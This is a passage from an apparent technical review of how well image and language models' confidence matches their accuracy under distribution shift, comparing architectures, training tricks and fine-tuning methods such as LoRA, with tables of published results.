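Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4 points for ConvNeXt-Base on ImageNet, but Pinto and colleagues measured only 2.9 and Vishniakov and colleagues 2.5. All three groups used versions pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the standard one. Binning can't explain the difference, since Pinto and colleagues got 2.8 with a second binning method.

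The accuracies also differ slightly (86.2% against 85.5%), so Hekler and colleagues may have used different weights or prepared the images differently. When Pinto and colleagues replaced a standard resizing and cropping procedure with the one recommended for each model, the accuracy of the largest BiT rose from 78.2% to 84.5% and its ECE fell from 9.4 to 6.3. But their ConvNeXt results didn't change, so the cause of the disagreement over ConvNeXt is unknown.

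The disagreement is another check on the role of underconfidence. The ECE of the ConvNeXt that started at 2.9 rose to 8.3 on ImageNet-A, while the one that started at 9.4 improved slightly. A user who knows only that a model is a ConvNeXt-Base can't tell which to expect.

Large initial underconfidence isn't unique to the newer group either. In the table above, the pretrained Swin's ECE falls from 8.5 on ImageNet to 5.1 on ImageNetV2 and 2.1 on ImageNet-R, then rises to 8.6 on ImageNet-A. A model that starts underconfident and ends overconfident would produce this pattern. Pinto and colleagues don't report whether Swin is overconfident or underconfident on each dataset, but it is hard to believe that it was overconfident from the start. If it had been overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, its confidence would have fallen by about 13 points between them, while its accuracy fell by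 only 10.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four collections of medical images, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They first trained only a new final layer, then the whole network, with smaller adjustments to the early layers.

| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, to detect cancer | 780 | 2 |
| Skin photographs, to identify types of lesion | 10,015 | 7 |
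| Retinal scans, to diagnose eye disease | 109,309 | 4 |
| Children's chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia | 5,586 | 2 |

The two convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because the differences that matter are often small and local, but they didn't test this explanation. The breast result is weak evidence about calibration because the test set was only part of a 780-image dataset. Even on all 780 images, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 3 points by chance with 15 bins.

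These results count against any general ranking of architectures by calibration. Minderer and colleagues had suggested that models without convolutions might be better calibrated because of their design. In the newer study, ViT has a lower ECE than ConvNeXt on ordinary ImageNet images before temperature scaling, a slightly higher one after it, and a higher one on all four medical tasks. Pinto and colleagues found no consistently best architecture either. A ViT had the lowest ECE on ImageNet, but Swin and ConvNeXt models did better than the ViTs on all four shifted datasets.

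The medical results also cast doubt on the idea that newer designs are inherently robust. Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of synthetic damage to the skin pictures, including black corners and stray lettering of the sort found in clinical photographs. This time, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, while ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the damaged pictures. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the falling ECEs on ImageNet came from how the models were trained, especially from pretraining on large amounts of similar data. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on medical images removed the initial underconfidence, so nothing offset the effect of the damage.

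The best recalibration method also differed between ImageNet and the medical tasks. On ImageNet, two flexible methods that fit a curve relating confidence to accuracy beat temperature scaling, while temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical tasks. Most of the medical calibration sets were much smaller than ImageNet's, so the flexible methods may have overfitted.

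### What makes a model underconfident?

Hekler and colleagues list several possible causes: architecture, pretraining data, strong data augmentation (altering the training images), and other techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They didn't try to separate the effects of these, because that would take many costly training runs.

Three common training techniques could plausibly lower confidence:

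- Label smoothing, with its target of 90% or so for the right answer, leaves a network that meets its targets underconfident if it is almost always right.
- Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 70% for "dog", which teaches the network to divide its probability.
- Strong augmentation crops, recolours or partly erases the training pictures. The network may learn a level of confidence that suits these harder pictures and is too low for clean ones.

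The most direct evidence is for label smoothing, which seems to have lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about ten points on both familiar and unfamiliar text. In the image models of Roschewitz and colleagues, the benefit of combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation disappeared after recalibration, as expected if these techniques mostly lower confidence on all inputs.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that combining mixup with ensembles made models underconfident and worse calibrated on CIFAR images. This happened with three types of ensemble, although earlier work had found that mixup and ensembles each improve calibration on their own. Label smoothing did similar harm when combined with ensembles. Averaging several models' predictions usually lowers confidence, as mixup and label smoothing do, so combining it with either technique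 can make an overconfident network underconfident.

Image models can be underconfident without large-scale pretraining. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) tested small transformers designed to work without extra pretraining data, and their accuracy exceeded their confidence in most bins. On CIFAR-10, one of them had an ECE of 7.88 points, compared with 2.69 for a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the transformer had the lower ECE, 5.69 compared with 12.7 for the ResNet.

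Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model is over- or underconfident either. Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and ViT were slightly underconfident after ordinary supervised training, but the CLIP versions of both were overconfident. The direction of the error therefore depends on something in the training, but this comparison doesn't show what. A direct test would be to retrain one ConvNeXt several times, leaving out label smoothing, mixup or strong augmentation in turn, and measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C.

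## Does good calibration on familiar data predict good calibration under shift?

Engineers often have to choose a model before they know what kind of shift it will face, so it would help if calibration on familiar data predicted calibration under shift. Two large studies disagree about whether it does. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data doesn't usually lead to better calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the models that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on three shifted datasets. The studies disagree partly because Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of getting confidence out of the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared networks of different designs.

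### Several methods on one network

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, both from scratch. They tested each on 80 damaged versions of its test images (16 kinds of damage at five severities). For a third task, predicting ad clicks from 37 million records, they created a shift by replacing some of the categories in the records with random ones.

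They compared the ordinary network and temperature scaling with several methods that average many predictions. Dropout, for example, averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. A version that needs less computation applies dropout only just before the last layer. They also tested ensembles, which did best overall. The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE, in points, across the shifted test sets.

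| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 13.6 |

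The methods had similarly low ECEs on pictures with little damage, but their ECEs diverged as the damage increased. Calibration on nearly clean pictures therefore did little to predict the gap of about 10 points between the two kinds of dropout on CIFAR-10. On the ad data, temperature scaling made calibration under shift worse than no correction. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score once Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved the digits far enough.

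Calibration on familiar data is still useful, since temperature scaling also improved calibration under shift on both image tasks. Tian and colleagues report that, averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut their network's ECE from 1.5 points to 0.3 on clean pictures and from 14.8 to 10.7 on damaged ones. But the scaled network's low ECE on clean pictures did not indicate how large its error would be on damaged ones. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that mixes the scores of all the classes, had an ECE of 0.5 on clean pictures and also 10.7 on damaged ones.

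A low ECE after temperature scaling is weak evidence that a model will stay calibrated under shift, since the temperature is fitted only to the familiar data. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the problem to difficulty, since models usually make more errors on a shifted test set and so need a different correction there.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. The larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under moderate or severe image corruption. These networks weren't pretrained, so the result agrees with other evidence that size alone doesn't protect calibration.

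### Comparing families of models

Minderer and colleagues accept that better calibration on familiar data needn't carry over to shifted data when comparing recalibration methods, but argue that it does when comparing model architectures. The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet remained unbeaten on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The researchers infer that we can reasonably expect good calibration on familiar data to carry over to unforeseen shifts.

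This finding is less surprising because it concerns accuracy and calibration together. The most accurate model in a group is always unbeaten, however poor its calibration, because no other model is more accurate, and it stays unbeaten on a new test set as long as it is still the most accurate. Minderer and colleagues also found that ECE on the shifted sets tended to follow ECE on ImageNet. But the models ranged from AlexNet to the large transformers of 2021, so they differed greatly in accuracy, and accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the shifted sets. Some of the apparent carry-over in calibration may therefore be due to accuracy carrying over.

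In their results, smaller models were slightly better calibrated than larger ones on clean pictures, but this reversed under heavy damage in most families. An engineer who picked the model with the lowest ECE on clean pictures from a family would therefore often have picked the wrong one for severe damage.

### When the order holds

The signed gap helps explain when a ranking carries over. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shift adds 8 points to every model's gap.

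| Model | Gap on familiar data | Gap after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +10 |
| B | +5 | +13 |
| C | −9 | −1 |

A's calibration error is closer to zero than B's both before and after the shift, so their order holds. But the order of A and C reverses. A's error is closer to zero on familiar data, while C's is much closer after the shift, because C started out so underconfident that the shift almost cancelled its error.

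When a shift adds the same amount to two models' gaps, their order holds if the average of the two gaps keeps its sign and reverses if the sign changes. That average goes from +3.5 to +11.5 for A and B, which keep their order, and from −3.5 to +4.5 for A and C, which swap. Two models that both start out overconfident will therefore keep their order under any shift that adds the same overconfidence to both. Rankings that mix overconfident and underconfident models are less reliable, as the results for the underconfident ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT showed.

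Shifts rarely add the same amount to every model, though. If the shift adds 12 points to A and 8 to B, A ends at +14 and B at +13, which erases A's three-point lead. Good models often differ by only a point or two on familiar data, while a severe shift can add ten points or more, so a modest difference in how models respond can reverse their starting order. For example, Pinto and colleagues' two versions of ConvNeXt-Base were almost level on ImageNet but far apart on ImageNet-A.

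The simple rule may also fail for a model that is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, because its ECE is larger than its signed gap.

### Accuracy carries over better than calibration

Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift much better than calibration on familiar data predicts calibration under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line.

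They first stretched both axes with the probit transform, which maps each accuracy to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. On this scale, going from 95% to 98% is the same distance as going from 50% to about 66%. R² measures the fit and equals 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
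| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |

Models still lost accuracy under these shifts, but those that were more accurate on familiar data usually stayed more accurate. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of task examples moved it along the same line relating the two accuracies. Pretraining on ImageNet also left models on the same line as other models for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. For the wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line, so pretraining sometimes changes how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy under shift.

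The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides. Models that were about 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital. This variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Results under some kinds of synthetic damage, especially random noise, also did not fit the pattern.

One reason not to expect a similar law for ECE is that the signed gap under shift depends on confidence as well as accuracy, and confidence can change without affecting accuracy. For example, running one network at ten different temperatures gives ten models with identical accuracy on every test set. They occupy the same point on Miller and colleagues' graph, but their ECEs differ on both familiar and shifted data.

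ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which determines whether a shift makes the error larger or smaller. A graph of the signed gap between confidence and accuracy might therefore show a clearer trend than a graph of ECE.

### A test on 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested both patterns on a wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, covering nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and built 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data from 36 datasets. For each measure, they computed the rank correlation between models' results on familiar and shifted data. The correlation was weakest for calibration, among measures that also included accuracy and resistance to adversarial attack. A separate statistical analysis suggested that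 ECE is largely independent of classification error.

Accuracy didn't always follow a line either. In some pairs, models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data had very different accuracy on shifted data. In others, all the models failed under shift, or there was no clear trend. But higher accuracy on familiar data never systematically went with lower accuracy under shift.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested the pretrained models on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, where accuracy followed the line almost perfectly. This pattern didn't hold on the tasks they fine-tuned the models for. Minderer and colleagues tested only on versions of ImageNet, so their result may come from an unusually regular kind of shift.

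ECE on artificially damaged images from the familiar dataset predicted ECE under natural shifts much better than ECE on the clean images did. Damaged images added little for most other measures. They probably helped with calibration because it depends heavily on whether confidence falls as images get harder, which can't be measured on clean images alone. Real data from another shifted source predicted calibration under shift best.

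Attempts to predict accuracy without labels suggest that confidence doesn't reliably follow accuracy under natural shifts. If it did, engineers could use confidence to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy on such data, some of them based on confidence, with 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on synthetic damage but generally failed on natural shifts. Several of the methods use other signals, such as how much different models agree, so the failures aren't all due to confidence.

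### Calibration and robustness in a large set of small networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, evaluated 117,702 convolutional networks (39,234 designs, each trained on three image datasets). They ranked the networks by ECE and by several measures of robustness, including accuracy on corrupted images. Among the 1,000 designs that were most accurate on CIFAR-10, ECE was strongly correlated with all the robustness measures and with ordinary accuracy. Among the 4,000 most accurate, the correlation disappeared for most of the measures but remained for a few, such as accuracy on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

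One explanation, which Tao and colleagues didn't test, is that a network too weak to fit its training data has little chance to become overconfident, so it may have a low ECE even though it is inaccurate and fragile. Among accurate networks, a low ECE is more informative.

The study compares ECE on clean images with accuracy on corrupted ones, so it doesn't show whether good calibration carries over to corrupted images. Most of the networks also had no pretraining. Tao and colleagues found that an architecture's calibration on one task poorly predicted its calibration on another. ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differed greatly, and among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, rankings on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet were negatively correlated. They reached similar conclusions with 11 pretrained transformers.

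### Calibration on several domains at once

Measuring calibration separately on several kinds of familiar data may be more informative than measuring it on all of them together. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a 90% chance of illness for some patients. In one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and in another 95% are. The classifier could look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data even though it is overconfident in the first hospital and underconfident in the second. It may be relying on a spurious feature, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays, whose link to the illness changes from place to place.

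Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated in every training domain can't be using spurious features.

- The classifier is linear and there are two possible labels. Within each label, the features follow normal distributions.
- Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the spurious ones have a mean and spread that depend on the domain.
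- There are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains aren't special cases that happen to line up. Almost any set of domains meets this second requirement.
- The classifier is perfectly calibrated in every training domain, which assumes unlimited data.

Such a classifier also stays calibrated in any new domain of the same kind. Naganuma and colleagues used this kind of result to explain why larger models were better calibrated on new styles of picture. But real networks aren't linear, and the theory requires many domains. Training on all five hospitals in Camelyon17 would cover at most two spurious features. Wald and colleagues describe the theory as motivation, not a full justification, for their methods.

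They then tried to make models calibrated in every domain on tasks from WILDS, a set of benchmarks with realistic shifts. One method fits a single rising curve from confidence to accuracy on the pooled data. Another method chooses the curve to reduce the error in the worst domain. The strongest method, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test sets after ordinary training, averaged over four runs.

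| Task | No correction | One pooled curve | Curve for the worst domain | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic comments, by demographic group | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The satellite result is good evidence for calibrating each domain separately, since the pooled curve barely helped and CLOvE added more than 11 points. The tissue result is less certain, because accuracy without correction had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across runs.

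The pooled curve produced 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained on toxic comments. With two classes, a rising curve can change an answer only by moving the threshold at which the model switches from "not toxic" to "toxic". It doesn't change which features the network uses, so this part of the gain probably has little to do with spurious features.

All these gains are in accuracy, so they don't show that calibration in several domains leads to calibration in a new one. In later tests, Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration across several domains went with better accuracy under shift on some tasks and worse accuracy on others.

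### Corrections for language models

Research on language models has mostly examined whether a correction fitted on one set of questions works on another, which is a narrower question than whether the best calibrated model on one set is also the best on another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections for Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on GSMHard, a harder version. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard for both models, but those fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K, probably because a correction fitted on hard problems lowers confidence too much on easier ones.

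The signed gap also helps explain this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measured the gap on three datasets and found that the models were overconfident on all of them, by different amounts. When two datasets had similar gaps, a correction fitted on one worked almost as well on the other as a correction fitted on that other dataset. As the gaps became less similar, fitting on the target data tended to work better. A correction could still transfer between datasets with different gaps if both gaps were in the same direction.

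Calibration also seems to carry over better between sets of questions on similar subjects. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses labelled answers to turn uncertainty scores into better estimates of whether an answer is right. The method still lowered ECE by about 13.9 points on average when the labels came from a different set of questions. Transfer was fairly stable between TriviaQA and SciQ, two sets of general and scientific questions, but weaker to and from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

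Training a model to report its confidence more accurately can also improve its calibration on other kinds of questions. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on maths problems improved calibration on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. The method carried over between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

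## Does the way a pretrained model is fine-tuned change its calibration under shift?

Temperature scaling corrects a model's calibration after training. Engineers can also try to protect calibration during fine-tuning by limiting changes to the pretrained weights. The last layer of a classifier, called the head, turns the network's internal representation of an input (its features) into a score for each category. The usual methods differ in how they treat the head and the layers below it.

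- Full fine-tuning. The engineer attaches a new head with random weights and trains the whole network on the task.
- Training only the last layer, also known as linear probing. The pretrained layers stay fixed and only the new head learns.
- Last layer first, then everything. The engineer trains the head alone, then continues with the whole network.
- Low-rank adapters (LoRA). The pretrained weight matrices stay fixed, and training adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, which has 589,824 numbers, a LoRA update of rank 8 has only 12,288 numbers to learn.
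- Adapters and prompts. Adapters are small extra layers between the fixed ones. Prefix tuning instead adds trainable vectors inside each layer, which work like extra words in front of the text.
- Weight averaging. The engineer fully fine-tunes a copy of the model, then averages each of its weights with the original.

### How fine-tuning could damage good features

Pretraining on varied data can give a network features that suit many kinds of input, including kinds missing from the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning may reshape these features to fit its own data and make them worse for other inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) derives this effect for a two-layer linear network.

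A tiny example shows the mechanism. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The model computes

answer = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ produce the feature and v is the head. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the model only has to learn that v should be 1. But x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

If training changes only v, then v ends at 1 and the model is right about every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. Starting from v = 0 and taking very small steps, it stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. It never changes b₂, because the update to each feature weight is proportional to its part of the input, and x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. The model then fits that data exactly, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1 it answers 0.79 instead of 1. Training the head first avoids this problem, because v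 is already 1 when the second stage begins, so no error remains to change b₁.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in ways the training data didn't, full fine-tuning leaves some error on the shifted data at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. Their proof that training the head first solves the problem applies only when the features are perfect.

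They then tested the idea on real networks and ten shifts. The table shows accuracy for the averages and four of the shifted sets.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only | Last layer, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Ten shifted sets, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches and tested on other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
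| Living17, other kinds of animal | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images, other continents | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the in-distribution data. The advantage also depended on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better on the shifted Living17 images (71% against 66%).

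The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. According to the theory, fine-tuning should move the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. On Living17, it moved them only about 13% more.

Kumar and colleagues report accuracy, not calibration, and their theory is about errors in a numerical answer and doesn't involve confidence. Their accuracy results still suggest what might happen to calibration. The fully fine-tuned model was 54 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, and the model with only a new last layer was 34 points less accurate. If confidence fell by the same amount in both models, confidence minus accuracy would grow by 20 points more after full fine-tuning. But confidence may not fall equally, so calibration has to be measured directly.

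### Last layers and averaged weights

Those measurements are scarcer for images. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) compared several versions of the two-stage method with training only the last layer. On DomainNet, the two-stage versions with extra augmentation were slightly more accurate and robust, but the last-layer-only versions were better calibrated.

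One reason may be the size of the head's weights. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that the weights grow while the head trains alone. Larger weights usefully limit how much the features change in the second stage, but they can also harm calibration. Doubling all the weights in a head without constant terms doubles every score, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 and raises confidence. The paper recommends temperature scaling, which can undo this.

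Weight averaging has a similar aim. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method for zero-shot models such as CLIP. It sets every weight to

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

where α is between 0 and 1. The original model copes better with shift and the fine-tuned one is more accurate on familiar data, and the average can keep much of both advantages.

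Averaging may also help calibration. When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose there are two classes and the fine-tuned model scores its answer 3 points above the alternative, which gives 95% confidence. If the original model has the same margin for the same answer, confidence stays at 95%. If it scores the other class 1 point higher, an equal average leaves a margin of 1 point, and confidence falls to 73%. Confidence would then fall most where the models disagree, which may happen more often on unfamiliar data. This argument is only theoretical. The method's reported strength is accuracy, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applied it to language models, focused on how often they solved maths problems.

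### Language models tuned in different ways

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* measures calibration directly, first on RoBERTa's pretraining task of predicting hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, RoBERTa's ECE ranged from 2.7 to 7.5 points across seven collections of text and was highest on tweets. With half hidden, the range rose only to 4.3–10.1 points.

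They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora question pairs (QQP) and tracked its confidence on unrelated text from Wikipedia. After three passes through the training data, the model was almost 100% confident on this text, more than on either the Quora questions or the tweets. So the original model's uncertainty hadn't carried over to the new task.

The researchers tested whether gentler fine-tuning would help, using the same three tasks and data split as Desai and Durrett. They tried LoRA, adapters, prefix tuning, and three ways of training the whole network while keeping it close to the original.

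- A weight penalty, proportional to the squared distance between each weight and its pretrained value.
- Mixout, which at each training step randomly puts most of the weights back to their pretrained values.
- Joint training, in which the model learns the task while also predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text, with the original model's predictions as the target.

The table shows ECE in points, averaged over five runs, without temperature scaling.

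| Method | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | QQP | Tweets (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Weight penalty | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
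| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

On the shifted data, every alternative has a lower ECE than full fine-tuning, except adapters on HellaSWAG, which do worse. On MNLI, the alternatives are within about a point of each other, too close to rank.

### Do the differences survive equal accuracy and temperature scaling?

LoRA must have improved calibration by making the model less confident, since better accuracy doesn't explain the gains. LoRA was 2 to 4 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on the three familiar test sets and 2.4 points less accurate on MNLI. On the tweets and HellaSWAG, the two methods were within a point of each other in accuracy, yet LoRA had the lower ECE. By contrast, in Kumar and colleagues' results, the gentler methods helped by keeping accuracy up.

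Lower confidence can come from a better response to the shift or from a model that is less confident about everything. For LoRA, the results on tweets suggest the second explanation. From the Quora questions to the tweets, ECE rose by 7.5 points with LoRA and by 7.7 with full fine-tuning, and LoRA's ECE was about a point and a half lower on both datasets. If nearly all of the error on tweets was overconfidence, both models were more confident about the tweets than about the Quora questions, despite being less accurate on them.

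LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning on HellaSWAG may come from its poor calibration before the shift. Its ECE on the familiar SWAG data was 5.12, the worst in the table. If LoRA was underconfident on SWAG and overconfident on HellaSWAG, its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose by about 9.5 points. If full fine-tuning was also overconfident on HellaSWAG, its gap rose by between 7.4 and 10.2 points. LoRA's calibration would then have held up no better under the shift, and a temperature fitted on SWAG would have removed the underconfidence that helped it. This is an inference, because the researchers don't report signed gaps, but LoRA's lower accuracy on SWAG (80.0% against 84.0%) also suggests that it had learned the task less completely.

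The researchers didn't use temperature scaling, which had reduced the ECE of Desai and Durrett's fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to 1.46 points on the same MNLI examples, as good as LoRA without scaling. Full fine-tuning with temperature scaling, which fits only one number, therefore gives most of the calibration benefit of gentler fine-tuning on MNLI without LoRA's loss of accuracy.

The result for joint training is harder to explain away. Its ECE was 1.27 points on the tweets, against 0.91 on the familiar Quora questions, even though accuracy fell by 4 points. Its confidence must therefore have fallen by at least 1.8 points. A temperature fitted on the Quora questions, where the model was already well calibrated, would have changed its confidence little. Joint training was also slightly more accurate on the tweets than full fine-tuning. When it used text from the task instead of Wikipedia, ECE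 on the tweets was 6.49 points, so the variety of the text seems to matter.

However, the researchers chose the settings for joint training using held-out examples from the shifted datasets as well as the familiar ones, which an engineer who doesn't know what shift to expect couldn't do. Joint training also takes up to twice as long as full fine-tuning and needs text like that used in pretraining.

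### Changing the loss instead

Another approach is to let fine-tuning change all the weights but discourage high confidence. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, fine-tuned BERT to sort newsgroup posts, scientific articles and Yahoo questions by topic. They added two kinds of artificial example during training. The first kind lies between two real examples and gets a blend of their labels. The second is a real example shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model is penalized for being confident about it.

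They tested on familiar texts and on texts from categories or collections that the model had never seen. They couldn't measure ECE on the unfamiliar texts because none of the model's options was correct, so they checked whether low confidence could be used to identify them. Their score averages how well this worked over confidence thresholds from 0 to 50%, and higher is better. The table averages the results over six datasets.

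| Method | ECE on familiar texts | Detection of unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.2 | 19.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 4.7 | 27.4 |
| Entropy regularisation | 4.5 | 29.6 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 3.5 | 37.4 |

The substantial gain in detection depended on the penalised examples. Without them, the score on one newsgroup dataset fell from 63.9 to 43.9. But the score uses only thresholds up to 50%, so any method that lowers all confidences tends to do better on it, which is probably why temperature scaling improved it. The results therefore don't show how well calibrated the method would be on a shifted dataset with the same categories, such as MNLI after fine-tuning on SNLI.

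Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, compared more of these techniques on RoBERTa, which they trained to classify questions by type, film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic. The most effective change to the loss was replacing the usual log-likelihood with the Brier score and adding light entropy regularisation. With all the training data, this lowered ECE from 9.51 to 6.75 points on the newsgroup posts and from 4.13 to 3.21 on the film reviews. With only a tenth of the data, ECE fell from 11.37 to 6.62 and from 7.42 to 5.68, but accuracy also fell by up to a point. The question set has only 500 test examples, too few to separate most of the methods.

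Data augmentation helped most when it produced varied examples. Mixup and a method that deletes, swaps, inserts and replaces words usually did better than adding punctuation marks. Kim and colleagues also found that, under the ordinary loss, the test log-likelihood worsened and the weights near the output grew as training went on. Guo and colleagues had seen a similar worsening in an image network trained from scratch.

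The two studies found different effects of label smoothing on newsgroup posts. It cut BERT's ECE from 11.61 to 6.15 in the study by Kong and colleagues, but raised RoBERTa's slightly, from 9.51 to 9.81, in the study by Kim and colleagues. The studies used different models, but they also tuned them differently. Kong and colleagues chose the strength of each method by calibration on held-out data, while Kim and colleagues chose it by accuracy, which tends to favour weaker smoothing.

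Kim and colleagues state that they addressed calibration only on familiar data. Their gains may not carry over to shifted data, since in Desai and Durrett's experiments label smoothing improved or worsened RoBERTa's calibration depending on the size of the shift.

### LoRA elsewhere, and in larger models

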